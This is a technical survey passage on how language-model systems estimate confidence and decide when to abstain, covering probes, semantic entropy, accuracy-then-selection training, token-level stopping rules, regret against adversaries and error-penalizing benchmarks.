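A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's hidden state h whether its answer is right. Usually it is a logistic regression:

estimated chance of being right = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

To train a confidence estimator, researchers collect the model's answers to questions with known answers, label each as right or wrong, and fit the weights w and the constant b to these labels, leaving the answering model unchanged.

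How well the confidence estimate works depends on which token's hidden state it uses. Orgad and colleagues read the state at the end of the answer itself, which is "Hartford" in the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For the Mistral model on TriviaQA, this gave an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the reply. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the AUROC rose only from 0.81 to 0.83. The method needs another model to find the answer inside each reply.

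Some of what a probe learns may be visible in the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than the best features of the prompt, such as its subject and difficulty category, and this gain was within the noise. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to signals from the model's output raised AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about identifiers in a knowledge base, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, but there was little room for improvement, since knowing which identifier the question was about already gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen.

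A probe that detects hard questions is still useful for abstaining, but only while the same features mark hard questions. Kadavath and colleagues trained a related classifier to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. Trained only on TriviaQA, it had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, 0.93 on arithmetic and 0.61 on predicting the last word of a story passage. Training it on the other tasks as well raised the AUROC for last-word prediction to 0.85. Orgad and colleagues likewise found that probes transferred only between tasks that required similar skills.

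### Costs and accuracy compared

| Estimator | Extra computation per answer | Labeled answers needed | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | None | None for ranking | Probability of this wording |
| P(True) | One short pass through the model | None for ranking, a few hundred for recalibration | Gap between "True" and "False" for this answer |
| Semantic entropy | About ten more replies, plus comparisons | None for ranking | Spread of the model's answers over different meanings |
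| Probe | Almost none | Hundreds or thousands | Chance of being right, learned from similar questions |

The choice of method also depends on access to the model. Probes need the hidden states, P(True) needs at least the probabilities of two tokens, and the simpler version of semantic entropy needs only the text of the replies.

Farquhar and colleagues compared similar estimators on 30 combinations of models and question sets. The average AUROC was 0.79 for semantic entropy, 0.70 for P(True), and 0.69 for a classifier on hidden states. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Later work has found such classifiers more competitive, perhaps because of larger training sets. Farquhar and colleagues used 400 training questions per dataset, while the experiments on the method described next used 5,000 to 10,000.

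### Training for accuracy, then selecting

TruthRL and similar methods teach a model to answer and to abstain at the same time, so a better result could come from either skill. To separate the two skills, Zhang and colleagues propose TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). The first stage is reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. In the second stage, a confidence estimator scores the trained model's answers, and the system withholds those that score below a threshold.

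A fair comparison has to hold coverage constant. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers and the second gives more right ones, but neither fact shows which is better at choosing what to answer, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

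Zhang and colleagues count how many questions an abstention-trained model answers, take the same number of TAPS's most confident answers, and compare the two error rates. They call this a comparison at matched coverage.

They also split the error rate into two parts. Let c be the coverage and r₀ the error rate of the original model when it answers everything. Then

risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

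G_ans is the number of errors that training corrected minus the number it introduced, as a share of the questions answered. G_dis is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model got wrong.

For example, suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it abslains on 30 questions, including 24 that it originally got wrong, so G_dis is 0.8. That leaves 16 of the original errors among the other 70 questions. If training also corrects five of them and breaks one right answer, 12 errors remain, and the risk is 12/70, or 17%. A selector that abstained on the same 30 questions but kept the original answers to the rest would have a risk of 16/70, or 23%, so the difference comes entirely from the trained model's better answers.

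The formula is exact, but its two parts are not entirely independent. An abstention counts as a success if the original model was wrong, even if the trained model would now answer correctly. G_ans also excludes any changed answer that the system withholds.

### What made TruthRL better

Zhang and colleagues used two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. The models answered questions from TriviaQA, PopQA and Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google queries, without documents to consult. For each of the nine combinations of model and dataset, every method started from the same model and used the same training questions.

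They first compared TruthRL with selection from the original model's answers. Averaged over the nine combinations, the share of abstentions that fell on the original model's errors was:

| Method | G_dis |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 59.5% |
| P(True) | 74.8% |
| Semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |

TruthRL was therefore no better than semantic entropy at choosing which questions to decline. Its advantage was in G_ans, which averaged 5.1 percentage points and was positive in all nine cases. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5, for example, TruthRL's error rate was 16.2%, compared with 22.1% for semantic entropy, even though semantic entropy chose its abstentions slightly better.

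### TAPS against methods that train abstention

If better answers explain TruthRL's lead, accuracy training should give selection the same benefit. The table shows average error rates at the coverage of each abstention-trained model. The number after TruthRL is its reward for abstaining:

| Method compared | Its own risk | Original model with a probe | TAPS with semantic entropy | TAPS with a probe |
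|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (−0.5) | 27.3% | 31.2% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
| TruthRL (0) | 26.9% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL (+0.5) | 28.1% | 31.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

TAPS with a probe had an error rate 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 points lower than UCPO's. A probe on the original model, without accuracy training, also beat both methods. Against the three versions of TruthRL, TAPS was 1.5 points better on average and had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons.

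TAPS's lead over TruthRL came entirely from the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, where TAPS with a probe won all nine comparisons by an average of 5.1 points. On the two instruction-tuned models, it won eight of 18, and its average error rate was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's, or 0.9 points higher with semantic entropy instead of the probe. The averages have no confidence intervals, and the 27 comparisons are not independent, because each TAPS model is compared with three similar versions of TruthRL. TAPS roughly matched TruthRL on the instruction-tuned models, but one reasoning model is too little evidence to conclude that it does better on reasoning models in general.

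A grading model labeled each answer right or wrong. Its labels matched human labels on 91% of a sample of 300 outputs, and in 25 of its 27 mistakes it marked a correct answer wrong. It therefore probably overstated the error rates, but to a similar extent before and after both kinds of training.

TAPS has a clearer advantage in control over coverage. TruthRL's coverage should fall gradually as the reward for abstaining rises from −1, the score of an error. At −1, Chow's threshold is zero, and the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, the threshold is only 0.05, but coverage dropped abruptly, and larger rewards changed it little. Adding a probe to a TruthRL model can only reduce coverage further, because the model produces no answers to the questions it declines. On Qwen3-8B, this combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage, so learned abstention may still contribute something that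 a probe alone does not.

### Accuracy training can weaken the confidence signal

Accuracy training raised the share of right answers in every setting, by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points, but its effect on how well confidence estimates ranked right answers above wrong ones was less consistent. For Llama, the average log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy often became much worse at this, especially on NQ and TriviaQA. Probes degraded less because Zhang and colleagues fitted a new one to each trained model.

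When Llama answered the same share of TriviaQA questions as R-Tuning, accuracy training raised its error rate from 7.1% to 9.7% with semantic entropy selecting the answers, but lowered it from 8.2% to 6.0% with a probe selecting them. The increase with semantic entropy was larger for Qwen2.5 on NQ. When the system answered only 15% of questions, its error rate rose from 19.8% to 36.9%, even though the model had become more accurate overall.

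These cases fit the earlier finding that reinforcement learning concentrates a model on its best guess. If all ten samples agree whether or not the answer is right, semantic entropy is low in both cases and does little to distinguish them. Accuracy training still lowered the error rate in 81 of 90 comparisons at matched coverage, by 3.6 points on average. But a developer should refit and retest the estimator after any further training, especially if the system will answer only the cases it is most confident about.

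### A learned selector on Qwen3-14B

Terven and colleagues compared selection with reinforcement learning on a single larger model. Their simplest selector was P(True) with recalibration. They also trained a selector on 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. To do this, they added small matrices to a separate copy of the model and trained it to give "True" a higher logit than "False" for right answers. All selectors judged the same answers, so any difference in results came from which answers were shown.

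The scoring used the bounded rewards described earlier, with 0 for an abstention. Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the learned selector raised coverage on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions from 20.2% to 30.9%, and the error rate among all the answers shown fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. The separate results for each threshold give a clearer picture:

| Questions | Threshold | Selector | Coverage | Errors among answers | Score per question |
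|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | Recalibrated P(True) | 40.2% | 23.0% | +0.048 |
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | Learned | About 41% | 16.2% | +0.077 |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | Recalibrated P(True) | 0.1% | 0% | +0.000 |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | Learned | 20.9% | 11.3% | +0.008 |
| NQ-Open | 0.65 | Recalibrated P(True) | 21.2% | 63.2% | −0.060 |
| NQ-Open | 0.65 | Learned | 14.7% | 45.7% | −0.016 |
| NQ-Open | 0.85 | Recalibrated P(True) | 0.2% | 100% | −0.002 |
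| NQ-Open | 0.85 | Learned | 4.3% | 33.8% | −0.008 |

Almost all the extra coverage on TriviaQA came from the stricter threshold, where recalibrated P(True) released only two answers. At a threshold of 0.65, the two selectors released about the same number of answers, but fewer of the learned selector's were wrong, which is better evidence of improved selection. The learned selector's AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for P(True). Using the 8,000 labels only to rescale P(True) gave no improvement, because rescaling cannot change the ranking.

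Terven and colleagues tested the learned selector on NQ-Open, a version of NQ for answering without source documents, keeping the recalibration they had fitted on TriviaQA. The selector again ranked answers better than P(True), with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.65, but its average score was −0.012, so a system that always abstained would have done better. At a threshold of 0.65, 46% of the answers shown were wrong, when at most 35% should have been.

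Some of those errors were grading mistakes. The automatic grader accepted only answers that exactly matched a listed reference, and a human review of 75 NQ responses found 19 correct answers that it had marked wrong. Correcting these raised the score to −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to +0.006. The selector may have roughly broken even, but the study gives no evidence that it was worth using on NQ.

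The reinforcement-learning experiments varied the number of responses in each comparison group, the range of thresholds in training, and whether the penalty followed the threshold in the prompt. None of these changes had a clear effect. Results differed between the three training runs of each version, and every confidence interval included zero. The best version averaged +0.009 on TriviaQA, below recalibrated P(True) at +0.024 and the learned selector at +0.042.

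A weakness of the reinforcement-learning reward is that its penalty has no effect on training unless some responses in a group abstain. If every response is an answer, raising the threshold lowers all their rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average cancels the change. The comparison also favored the selector by training it on 2,000 questions, while the reinforcement-learning runs used 504. However, the 12 reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours, and the three selector runs took only 1.9. Selection was the better use of a small budget in this study, but the results do not establish how well reinforcement learning would do with a larger one.

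### Limiting the number of right answers lost

Adding abstention to a working system can take away answers that its users rely on. This loss may not show up in average accuracy, because a new method may correct some errors while losing other right answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) proposes ReFrain, a method that sets a limit on these losses.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images and text, after further training on multiple-choice questions about images. Some test questions had no valid answer, for example because the right option was missing or the image did not match. For these questions, the correct response was "none of the above".

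ReFrain trains a probe on the logits for the first token of the reply to predict whether a question is answerable. On a separate calibration set, it finds the highest threshold at which the system would lose no more than a chosen share of right answers. Questions that score below the threshold get "none of the above", and all other replies stay the same. The system can therefore change a right answer to "none of the above" but not to any other wrong option, and it cannot correct an error on an answerable question.

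The main test had 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable cases:

| Method | Correct abstentions | Right answers lost | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted model alone | 54.6% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, limit 0% | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, limit 0.5% | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| Same probe, ordinary cut-off of 0.5 | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |
| CLIP-UP (training with an added image-matching signal) | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
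| Ordinary fine-tuning to abstain | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |

The threshold alone caused the difference between 8 and 298 lost answers. CLIP-UP lost 62 answers even though its accuracy on answerable questions was only 0.4 points below the adapted model's. The losses also fell heavily on answers that the earlier training had corrected. Of these 57 answers, ReFrain with a limit of 0.5% kept 55, CLIP-UP kept 40 and ordinary fine-tuning kept 23.

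There is still an argument for training the model to abstain, because ordinary fine-tuning led it to abstain on far more unanswerable questions than ReFrain did within its limits. On a new set of science diagrams, the fine-tuned model abstained correctly on 71% of unanswerable cases, compared with 66% for ReFrain at the 0.5% limit. Fine-tuning lost four right answers and corrected five errors, while ReFrain lost none of 912 right answers. Which method is better depends on how much worse it is to lose a right answer than to leave an error uncorrected.

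Answerability is also a different target from correctness. Although another scorer predicted whether the model's answer was right with an AUROC of 0.90, it raised correct abstentions only to 58% under the same 0.5% limit, compared with 74% for the answerability probe. An estimator should therefore be trained to predict the specific reason for abstaining.

### Whether abstention has to be learned inside the model

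The TAPS results suggest that, on short factual questions, the model that answers does not also have to learn when to decline. A separate estimator chose abstentions about as well as TruthRL did, and ordinary accuracy training accounted for most of the remaining benefit. Terven and colleagues' results also support this, though their reinforcement-learning runs were too small to be a strong test of teaching the answering model to abstain.

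Abstention still requires learning. The most reliable estimators in these studies, the probes and the learned selector, were all trained on labeled answers to similar questions. The NQ-Open results show what can happen when the questions change. Moving the decision outside the model makes the estimator easier to replace, but someone still has to collect labeled answers to the kinds of questions users ask.

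The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current systems. Kadavath et al. and Farquhar et al. both found that P(True) improved with model size, so the best estimator for a small model may not be the best for a large one. Zhang et al. leave larger models, questions with retrieved documents and multi-step tasks to future work.

There is less evidence for tasks beyond short factual answers, but it is encouraging. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained a probe on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict whether a program the model had not yet written would be correct. On 444 programming tasks, the probe's AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone, and it was still 0.84 after adjusting for length. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language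 Models* (2026), asking for complete responses instead of short answers to the same 218 questions about images raised the AUROC of P(True) from 0.63 to 0.73 but barely changed that of semantic entropy.

A long reply can contain nine true statements and one false one, so withholding the whole reply also loses the true ones. Farquhar and colleagues instead split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the method averaged the semantic entropy over the questions. Overall, this identified false claims better than P(True) did, although P(True) was slightly ahead once the system had rejected the least certain 20% of claims. The method also required several new questions and answers for every claim.

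## Decisions that unfold over many tokens or many rounds

The confidence estimators in the previous section mostly score an answer once, after the model has finished it. A model that writes out its reasoning may produce hundreds of tokens before it answers, and its chance of answering correctly changes as it writes. A system could therefore decide at every token whether to continue or abstain. Other systems act repeatedly on a model's forecasts, sometimes against an opponent who wants them to fail. In both cases, the margin for a single choice doesn't account for what happens afterwards.

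### The value of a partial answer

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, make abstaining an action that the system can take at every token. A right final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed reward r between 0 and 1. The value of a partial answer is the probability that it ends up correct if the model continues as usual:

V(x, y₁…yₜ) = P(final answer is right | prompt x and tokens y₁…yₜ)

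This value is the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Davidov and colleagues illustrate this in their conference slides with the question "What is half of 24?" The model has written "To halve 24 : 24", and the next token is ÷ with a probability of 0.82 or × with a probability of 0.18. The value is 0.95 after ÷ and 0.27 after ×, so before the choice it is

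0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.27 ≈ 0.83

A single token can therefore take the value from 0.83 to 0.95 or 0.27.

### The stopping rule and its guarantee

The system abstains as soon as V falls below r. With r = 0.5, it continues when V is 0.83 and abstains if the model writes ×. If V then stays above 0.5 whenever the model writes ÷, the expected reward is 0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.5 ≈ 0.87. Without the option to abstain, it would be 0.83.

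Davidov and colleagues proved that, if the system knows V exactly, this rule earns at least as much on average as always answering, always abstaining, or applying the same threshold to the prompt alone. It is also guaranteed to do at least as well as a check at a later fixed position, provided that once the value has fallen below r, it is still below r at that position.

Without this condition, the rule can stop too soon. Suppose r is 0.85 in the example. The value of 0.83 is already below r, so the system abstains and earns 0.85. If it waited for one more token, it could continue after ÷ and abstain after ×, for an expected reward of 0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.85 ≈ 0.93. The rule misses this gain because V is calculated as if the model will always finish its answer, with no option to abstain later.

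The condition is hard to satisfy late in an answer. Whenever V is above zero, some continuations end correctly, and along those the value must eventually rise to 1. If the number of tokens did not matter and the system could compute V exactly, the best policy would be to finish every answer and withhold the wrong ones. With r = 0.5, that policy would score about 0.91 in the example, compared with 0.87 for the stopping rule. The case for stopping early therefore depends largely on saving computation, which the reward does not include.

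Davidov and colleagues also proved that the rule is the best possible policy if the underlying model is optimal. This assumption is very strong, because such a model would already correctly answer every question that has a right answer.

They also show that if no single token changes V by more than L, abstaining partway through raises the average reward by at most L times the share of questions on which it happens. For example, if L = 0.05 and the system abstains partway through 40% of questions, the average reward rises by at most 0.02. The gain is small because the system stops as soon as V falls below r, when abstaining is only slightly better than continuing.

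### Estimating the value with a probe

To estimate V, Davidov and colleagues train a probe on complete solutions written by the model. They label each solution as right or wrong, and the probe learns to predict that label from the hidden state at every token position. Predicting V at each position minimizes the expected cross-entropy loss, provided the probe can represent V.

The estimates were not perfectly calibrated, so the researchers chose the cut-off that gave the desired abstention rate on held-out questions. This requires only that the estimates rank cases well. On new questions, the actual rate differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average.

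They tested it on GSM8K and on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The alternatives were a probe, a yes-or-no question to the model about whether it could answer correctly, and a version of the model fine-tuned to abstain. Each made its decision either before the solution began or after a fixed number of tokens. On OlympiadBench, with every method abstaining on 90% of questions, accuracy on the rest was:

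| Model | Without abstention | Best check before writing | Best check after 100 tokens | Check at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

Such a high abstention rate also withholds many right answers. Out of 100 questions, Phi-3-mini would get 16 right if it answered them all, but the system shows only about six of those. On GSM8K at an abstention rate of 70%, checking every token gave 97.5% accuracy for Phi-3-mini and 99.0% for Qwen, compared with 87.1% and 88.5% for the best check after 20 tokens.

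The experiments did not include a check on the finished answer. Every answer the system shows has also passed the check at its last tokens, when almost the whole solution is available. Some of the improvement may therefore come from judging nearly complete answers, which an ordinary probe can do with one check at the end.

The computational savings are clearer. Even at a 10% abstention rate, the system stopped within the first half of the solution on average. It saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as a probe that declined questions before the model wrote anything. At a 90% abstention rate, that range rose to 92% to 95%.

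A probe trained on one of the two mathematics sets also beat the alternatives on the other, though both sets require similar skills. In a separate test on avoiding toxic text, the system let through only non-toxic responses at an abstention rate of 30%, while the best alternative needed a rate of 60% to do the same.

### Stopping in order to answer

A system can also stop the reasoning early and answer from what the model has written so far. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) surveys methods that do this to save computation. Deciding when to stop requires knowing whether more reasoning would help, which can't be determined from the current chance of being right.

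*OS-Pruner* (2026) proves that a threshold on current correctness can't always determine when to stop. Its example is two partial solutions that have the same small chance of being right if the model answers now. The first needs only one more token to reach the right answer, while the second continues for many more tokens and ends up wrong. The system should continue the first and stop the second, but any such threshold gives the same decision for both. If the system can also abstain, it has to compare the reward for abstaining with the values of answering now and continuing.

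Repeated checking creates another problem, because each check could stop the reasoning by mistake. If 100 independent checks each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 63%. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) instead accumulates evidence over the whole solution and limits the total chance of a false alarm to a level the user chooses. The same test determines when to answer early and when to abstain, without needing held-out questions to set a threshold. However, limiting false alarms does not directly limit the error rate among the answers.

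### Why token margins are not outcome margins

A margin between next tokens measures which token the model is more likely to write, while a margin between outcomes measures which token is more likely to lead to a right answer. The first and last rows below use made-up numbers, and the middle row is the example from Davidov and colleagues:

| Next tokens | Probabilities | Logit gap | Values after each token | Gap in value |
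|---|---|---|---|---|
| "company" or "company's" | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0 |
| ÷ or × | 0.82, 0.18 | 1.5 | 0.95, 0.27 | 0.68 |
| A confident mistake or the correct step | 0.99, 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.20, 0.90 | −0.70 |

*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives "company" and "company's" as an example of tokens that can be nearly tied without affecting the answer. A system that abstained whenever the token margin was small would stop there unnecessarily. In the last row, the token margin is wide but favors the worse outcome. The value before that choice is only about 0.21, so a value rule with r = 0.5 would abstain before the model made the mistake.

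The same paper finds the tokens that matter by replacing a token with alternatives, having the model complete the text several times, and counting how often the final answer changes. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) found that resampling even a punctuation mark could lead to a very different outcome. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a way to train on "pivotal tokens", which sharply change the chance of success.

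Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, estimated the value after every token by having the model complete the solution 64 times from that point. They call a token a cliff if the estimate drops by more than 0.1 plus an allowance for sampling noise. They then took Llama 3.1 8B's wrong solutions to grade-school problems and generated new completions from just before and just after the first cliff token. Completions that started before it were right 60% of the time, compared with 23% for those that kept it.

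In Qwen3-8B, 47.9% of the cliffs were tokens that the model chose with a probability above 0.99. These are unlikely to be real drops and more likely to be sampling noise. Because V averages over the possible next tokens, a token with a probability of 0.99 can lower it by at most 0.01, as long as the completions use the same probabilities. Even if the true value stayed at 0.5, about three positions in 1,000 would pass the test by chance, and a long solution has many positions. The Llama comparison is stronger evidence that cliffs exist, because it used new completions.

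Solutions can also recover. Ko and colleagues report that 32.4% of the 358 solutions with at least one cliff still reached the right answer, although false cliffs may inflate this figure. In one solution, the estimated value fell from 0.69 to 0.34 and later from 0.44 to 0.16, then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic. A stopping rule with r = 0.3 would have abstained at 0.16, before the model reached the right answer.

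Measuring values this way is too expensive for routine use. The study needed 4,047 GPU-hours for 1,610 solutions, or about 2.5 hours each.

### Acting on forecasts against an opponent

In repeated decisions, a system may use a next-token predictor to forecast events such as price movements or an opponent's moves. Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, ask when acting on these forecasts works even if an adversary chooses the events. In each round, the system chooses an action, the adversary chooses an event without seeing that action, and the system then learns what the event was. Over T rounds,

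regret = (score of the best fixed action in hindsight − system's score) / T

For example, suppose a system guesses 0 or 1 in each of 100 rounds and gets 45 right, while the adversary plays 1 in 60 of them. Always guessing 1 would have scored 60, so its regret is 0.15. A system has low regret if its regret shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the adversary does. Low regret doesn't guarantee a high score, because every fixed action may do badly.

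If events come from the distribution the model has learned, choosing the action with the highest expected score does at least as well on average as any fixed action. This policy fails against an adversary who knows the model, because the adversary can work out each guess and play the opposite. The system then scores zero, while always guessing the more frequent of the two numbers would have been right at least half the time, so the regret is at least 0.5.

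Mohri and colleagues therefore have the system choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the decision margin. If one action's expected score is m higher than another's, the system is exp(m√T) times as likely to choose it, where T is the number of rounds. With 10,000 rounds, a margin of 0.02 makes the better action about seven times as likely, and a margin of 0.10 makes it about 22,000 times as likely.

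Randomized choices also need forecasts that adapt. A model that always gives 1 a probability of one-third will almost always choose 0, so an adversary can beat it by always playing 1. The Pólya urn, a simple predictor, avoids this problem by forecasting each event roughly in proportion to how often it has occurred. With the randomized choice above, it has low regret against any adversary.

### When changing the training data is enough

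If a model can use the whole history, a developer can give it low regret while barely changing its predictions on ordinary data. The modified model follows the original until its regret is clearly higher than the urn's, then switches permanently to the urn. A switch is very unlikely if the events come from the original distribution. With two actions and 1,000 rounds, for example, the developer can set the rule so that the chance of switching is at most two in a million. The modified model's sequences define a new training distribution almost identical to the old one.

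With a bounded context, it can be impossible to keep regret low while staying close to the original model. Mohri and colleagues proved that for some models whose context covers half of the rounds, any modified model with the same context length must either differ from the original by more than 1/24 or have regret above 1/24 against some sequence, with both measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

An example with a two-bit context shows why. Suppose the original model predicts the repeating sequence 0011, so it predicts 1 after 00 or 01 and 0 after 11 or 10. An adversary always plays the opposite of the prediction, so starting from 00, it keeps playing 0 while the model keeps predicting 1. To detect the error, the model would need the two bits before a prediction and the bit that followed, but its context holds only two bits. If the starting bits are random, every pair is equally common under the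 predicted pattern and the adversary's, so the visible pair doesn't indicate which pattern produced it.

A longer context solves the problem, with regret falling roughly as one over the square root of the number of added tokens. But the guarantee can require a lot of context. With 1,000 added tokens and 10,000 rounds, the paper's formula limits regret only to about 0.47 if the chance of departing from the original model is at most one in 1,000.

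Mohri and colleagues also trained small transformers on sequences of 1,024 bits. In the original data, 1 had a probability of one-third in the first half and two-thirds in the second. For the modified version, they added urn sequences on which the original model had high regret, and trained only on the part after the regret became high. The new model's regret was near or below zero on all eight test distributions. On the original distribution it stayed at about −0.16, because the model had learned when the probabilities change and so did better than any fixed guess.

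The modified model's next-bit probabilities differed from the original's by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.016 between two original models trained from different random starting points. But all eight test distributions generated bits at random, so the experiment did not include an opponent who reacts to the model.

These results concern regret in a system that cannot abstain. If a developer added abstaining as an action with a fixed payoff, the low-regret guarantee would still apply with unlimited context. The system would then do almost as well, on average, as one that abstained in every round. But the guarantee would not ensure that it abstained in the right rounds, because regret compares its total score only with the score from repeating a single action in every round.

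## Setting the abstention threshold when costs and conditions change

An operator who knows the value of a correct answer, an error and an abstention can calculate the abstention threshold with a simple formula. The threshold is harder to set when developers tune models for a different scoring rule, when users ask new kinds of questions, or when nobody can quantify the harm an error would do.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

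Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because developers optimize for accuracy tests, which don't penalize errors. Their full figures for SimpleQA show how small a penalty would put the more cautious model ahead:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

If each error lost λ points, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score 22 − 26λ and the other model 24 − 75λ, so GPT-5-thinking-mini would lead for any λ above about 0.04.

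Kalai and colleagues don't think a few new tests would solve the problem, because hundreds of accuracy tests would still reward guessing. They want the main tests to penalize errors more than abstentions. The 2026 version of their paper proposes open rubrics, which include the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. The same question can then appear with different penalties, and a model that is 70% confident should answer when the penalty is 1 and abstain when it is 9. Models mostly failed to adapt this way in the RiskEval tests.

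### Announcing payoffs in the prompt

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses announced payoffs to make existing models more selective without retraining them. Its prompt asks for an answer and a confidence level, and offers +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected payoff is 2p − 1, which is above 0.4 when p is above the threshold of 0.7. The prompt also lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence.

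After each abstention, the researchers made the model give its best guess, which shows how many right answers the abstentions withheld. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on the factual questions of PopQA. The last column applies the announced payoffs to every method:

| Method | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Right answers kept | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53.3% | 99.4% | −0.05 |
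| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29.0% | 22.0% | 46.8% | 0.45 |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 82.2% | 0.37 |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 80.8% | 0.34 |

A model that always abstained would earn 0.40, more than I-CALM did. Only 64.5% of I-CALM's answers were right, which is below the 70% that the payoffs require, so the model still answered too often.

Zong and colleagues judge the method by a different measure, the share of errors withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. I-CALM scored 0.44 on this measure, compared with 0.35 for simply permitting the model to abstain. They report that I-CALM improved on a cut-off on stated confidence by an average of 28.7% across three models. Most of the improvement comes from Llama 3 8B, where the measure rose from 0.28 to 0.49. For GPT-5 mini, it fell from 0.48 to 0.44.

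The size of the penalty had almost no effect. Without the five principles, 41.8% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong when the penalty was 1 point, and 42.5% were wrong when it was 100, although the larger penalty should raise the threshold from 0.70 to above 0.99. Raising the payoff for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points lowered the error rate to 28.5%. Even then, the model gave 68% of the right answers it had available, each of which earned 1 point when abstaining would have earned 40. Announced payoffs can make a model more cautious, but an operator can't rely on them to set a particular threshold.

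### Current scores on a test that penalizes errors

AA-Omniscience is a test of difficult factual questions from many fields. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. When Artificial Analysis (2025) released the test in November 2025, it reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero. On an earlier version of the *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. On a recent version, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67.

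The accuracy figures make it possible to work out how the two Claude models differ:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

The newer model got more questions right and fewer wrong, but it didn't abstain more often. When it failed to give the right answer, it still gave a wrong one more than half the time. With a penalty of 9 per wrong answer, the same replies would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, while always abstaining would score 0. A high index therefore doesn't show that a model is ready for uses where errors are penalized much more heavily.

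General ability is also a poor guide to this kind of reliability. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) found that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on a broad index of ability but poorly on the paper's own index, because they gave so many wrong answers. The older Llama 3.1 405B did better than several models with more general ability. On the earlier leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. This can happen because, as Kalai and colleagues explain, a model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough.

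### Guarantees from held-out data

If an operator sets a maximum error rate instead of a penalty, conformal methods can turn that limit into a cut-off by using held-out questions with known answers. The basic version limits the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. As the cut-off loosens, this share can only rise, so the system can use the loosest cut-off for which

(wrong answers on the held-out questions + 1) / (number of held-out questions + 1) ≤ limit

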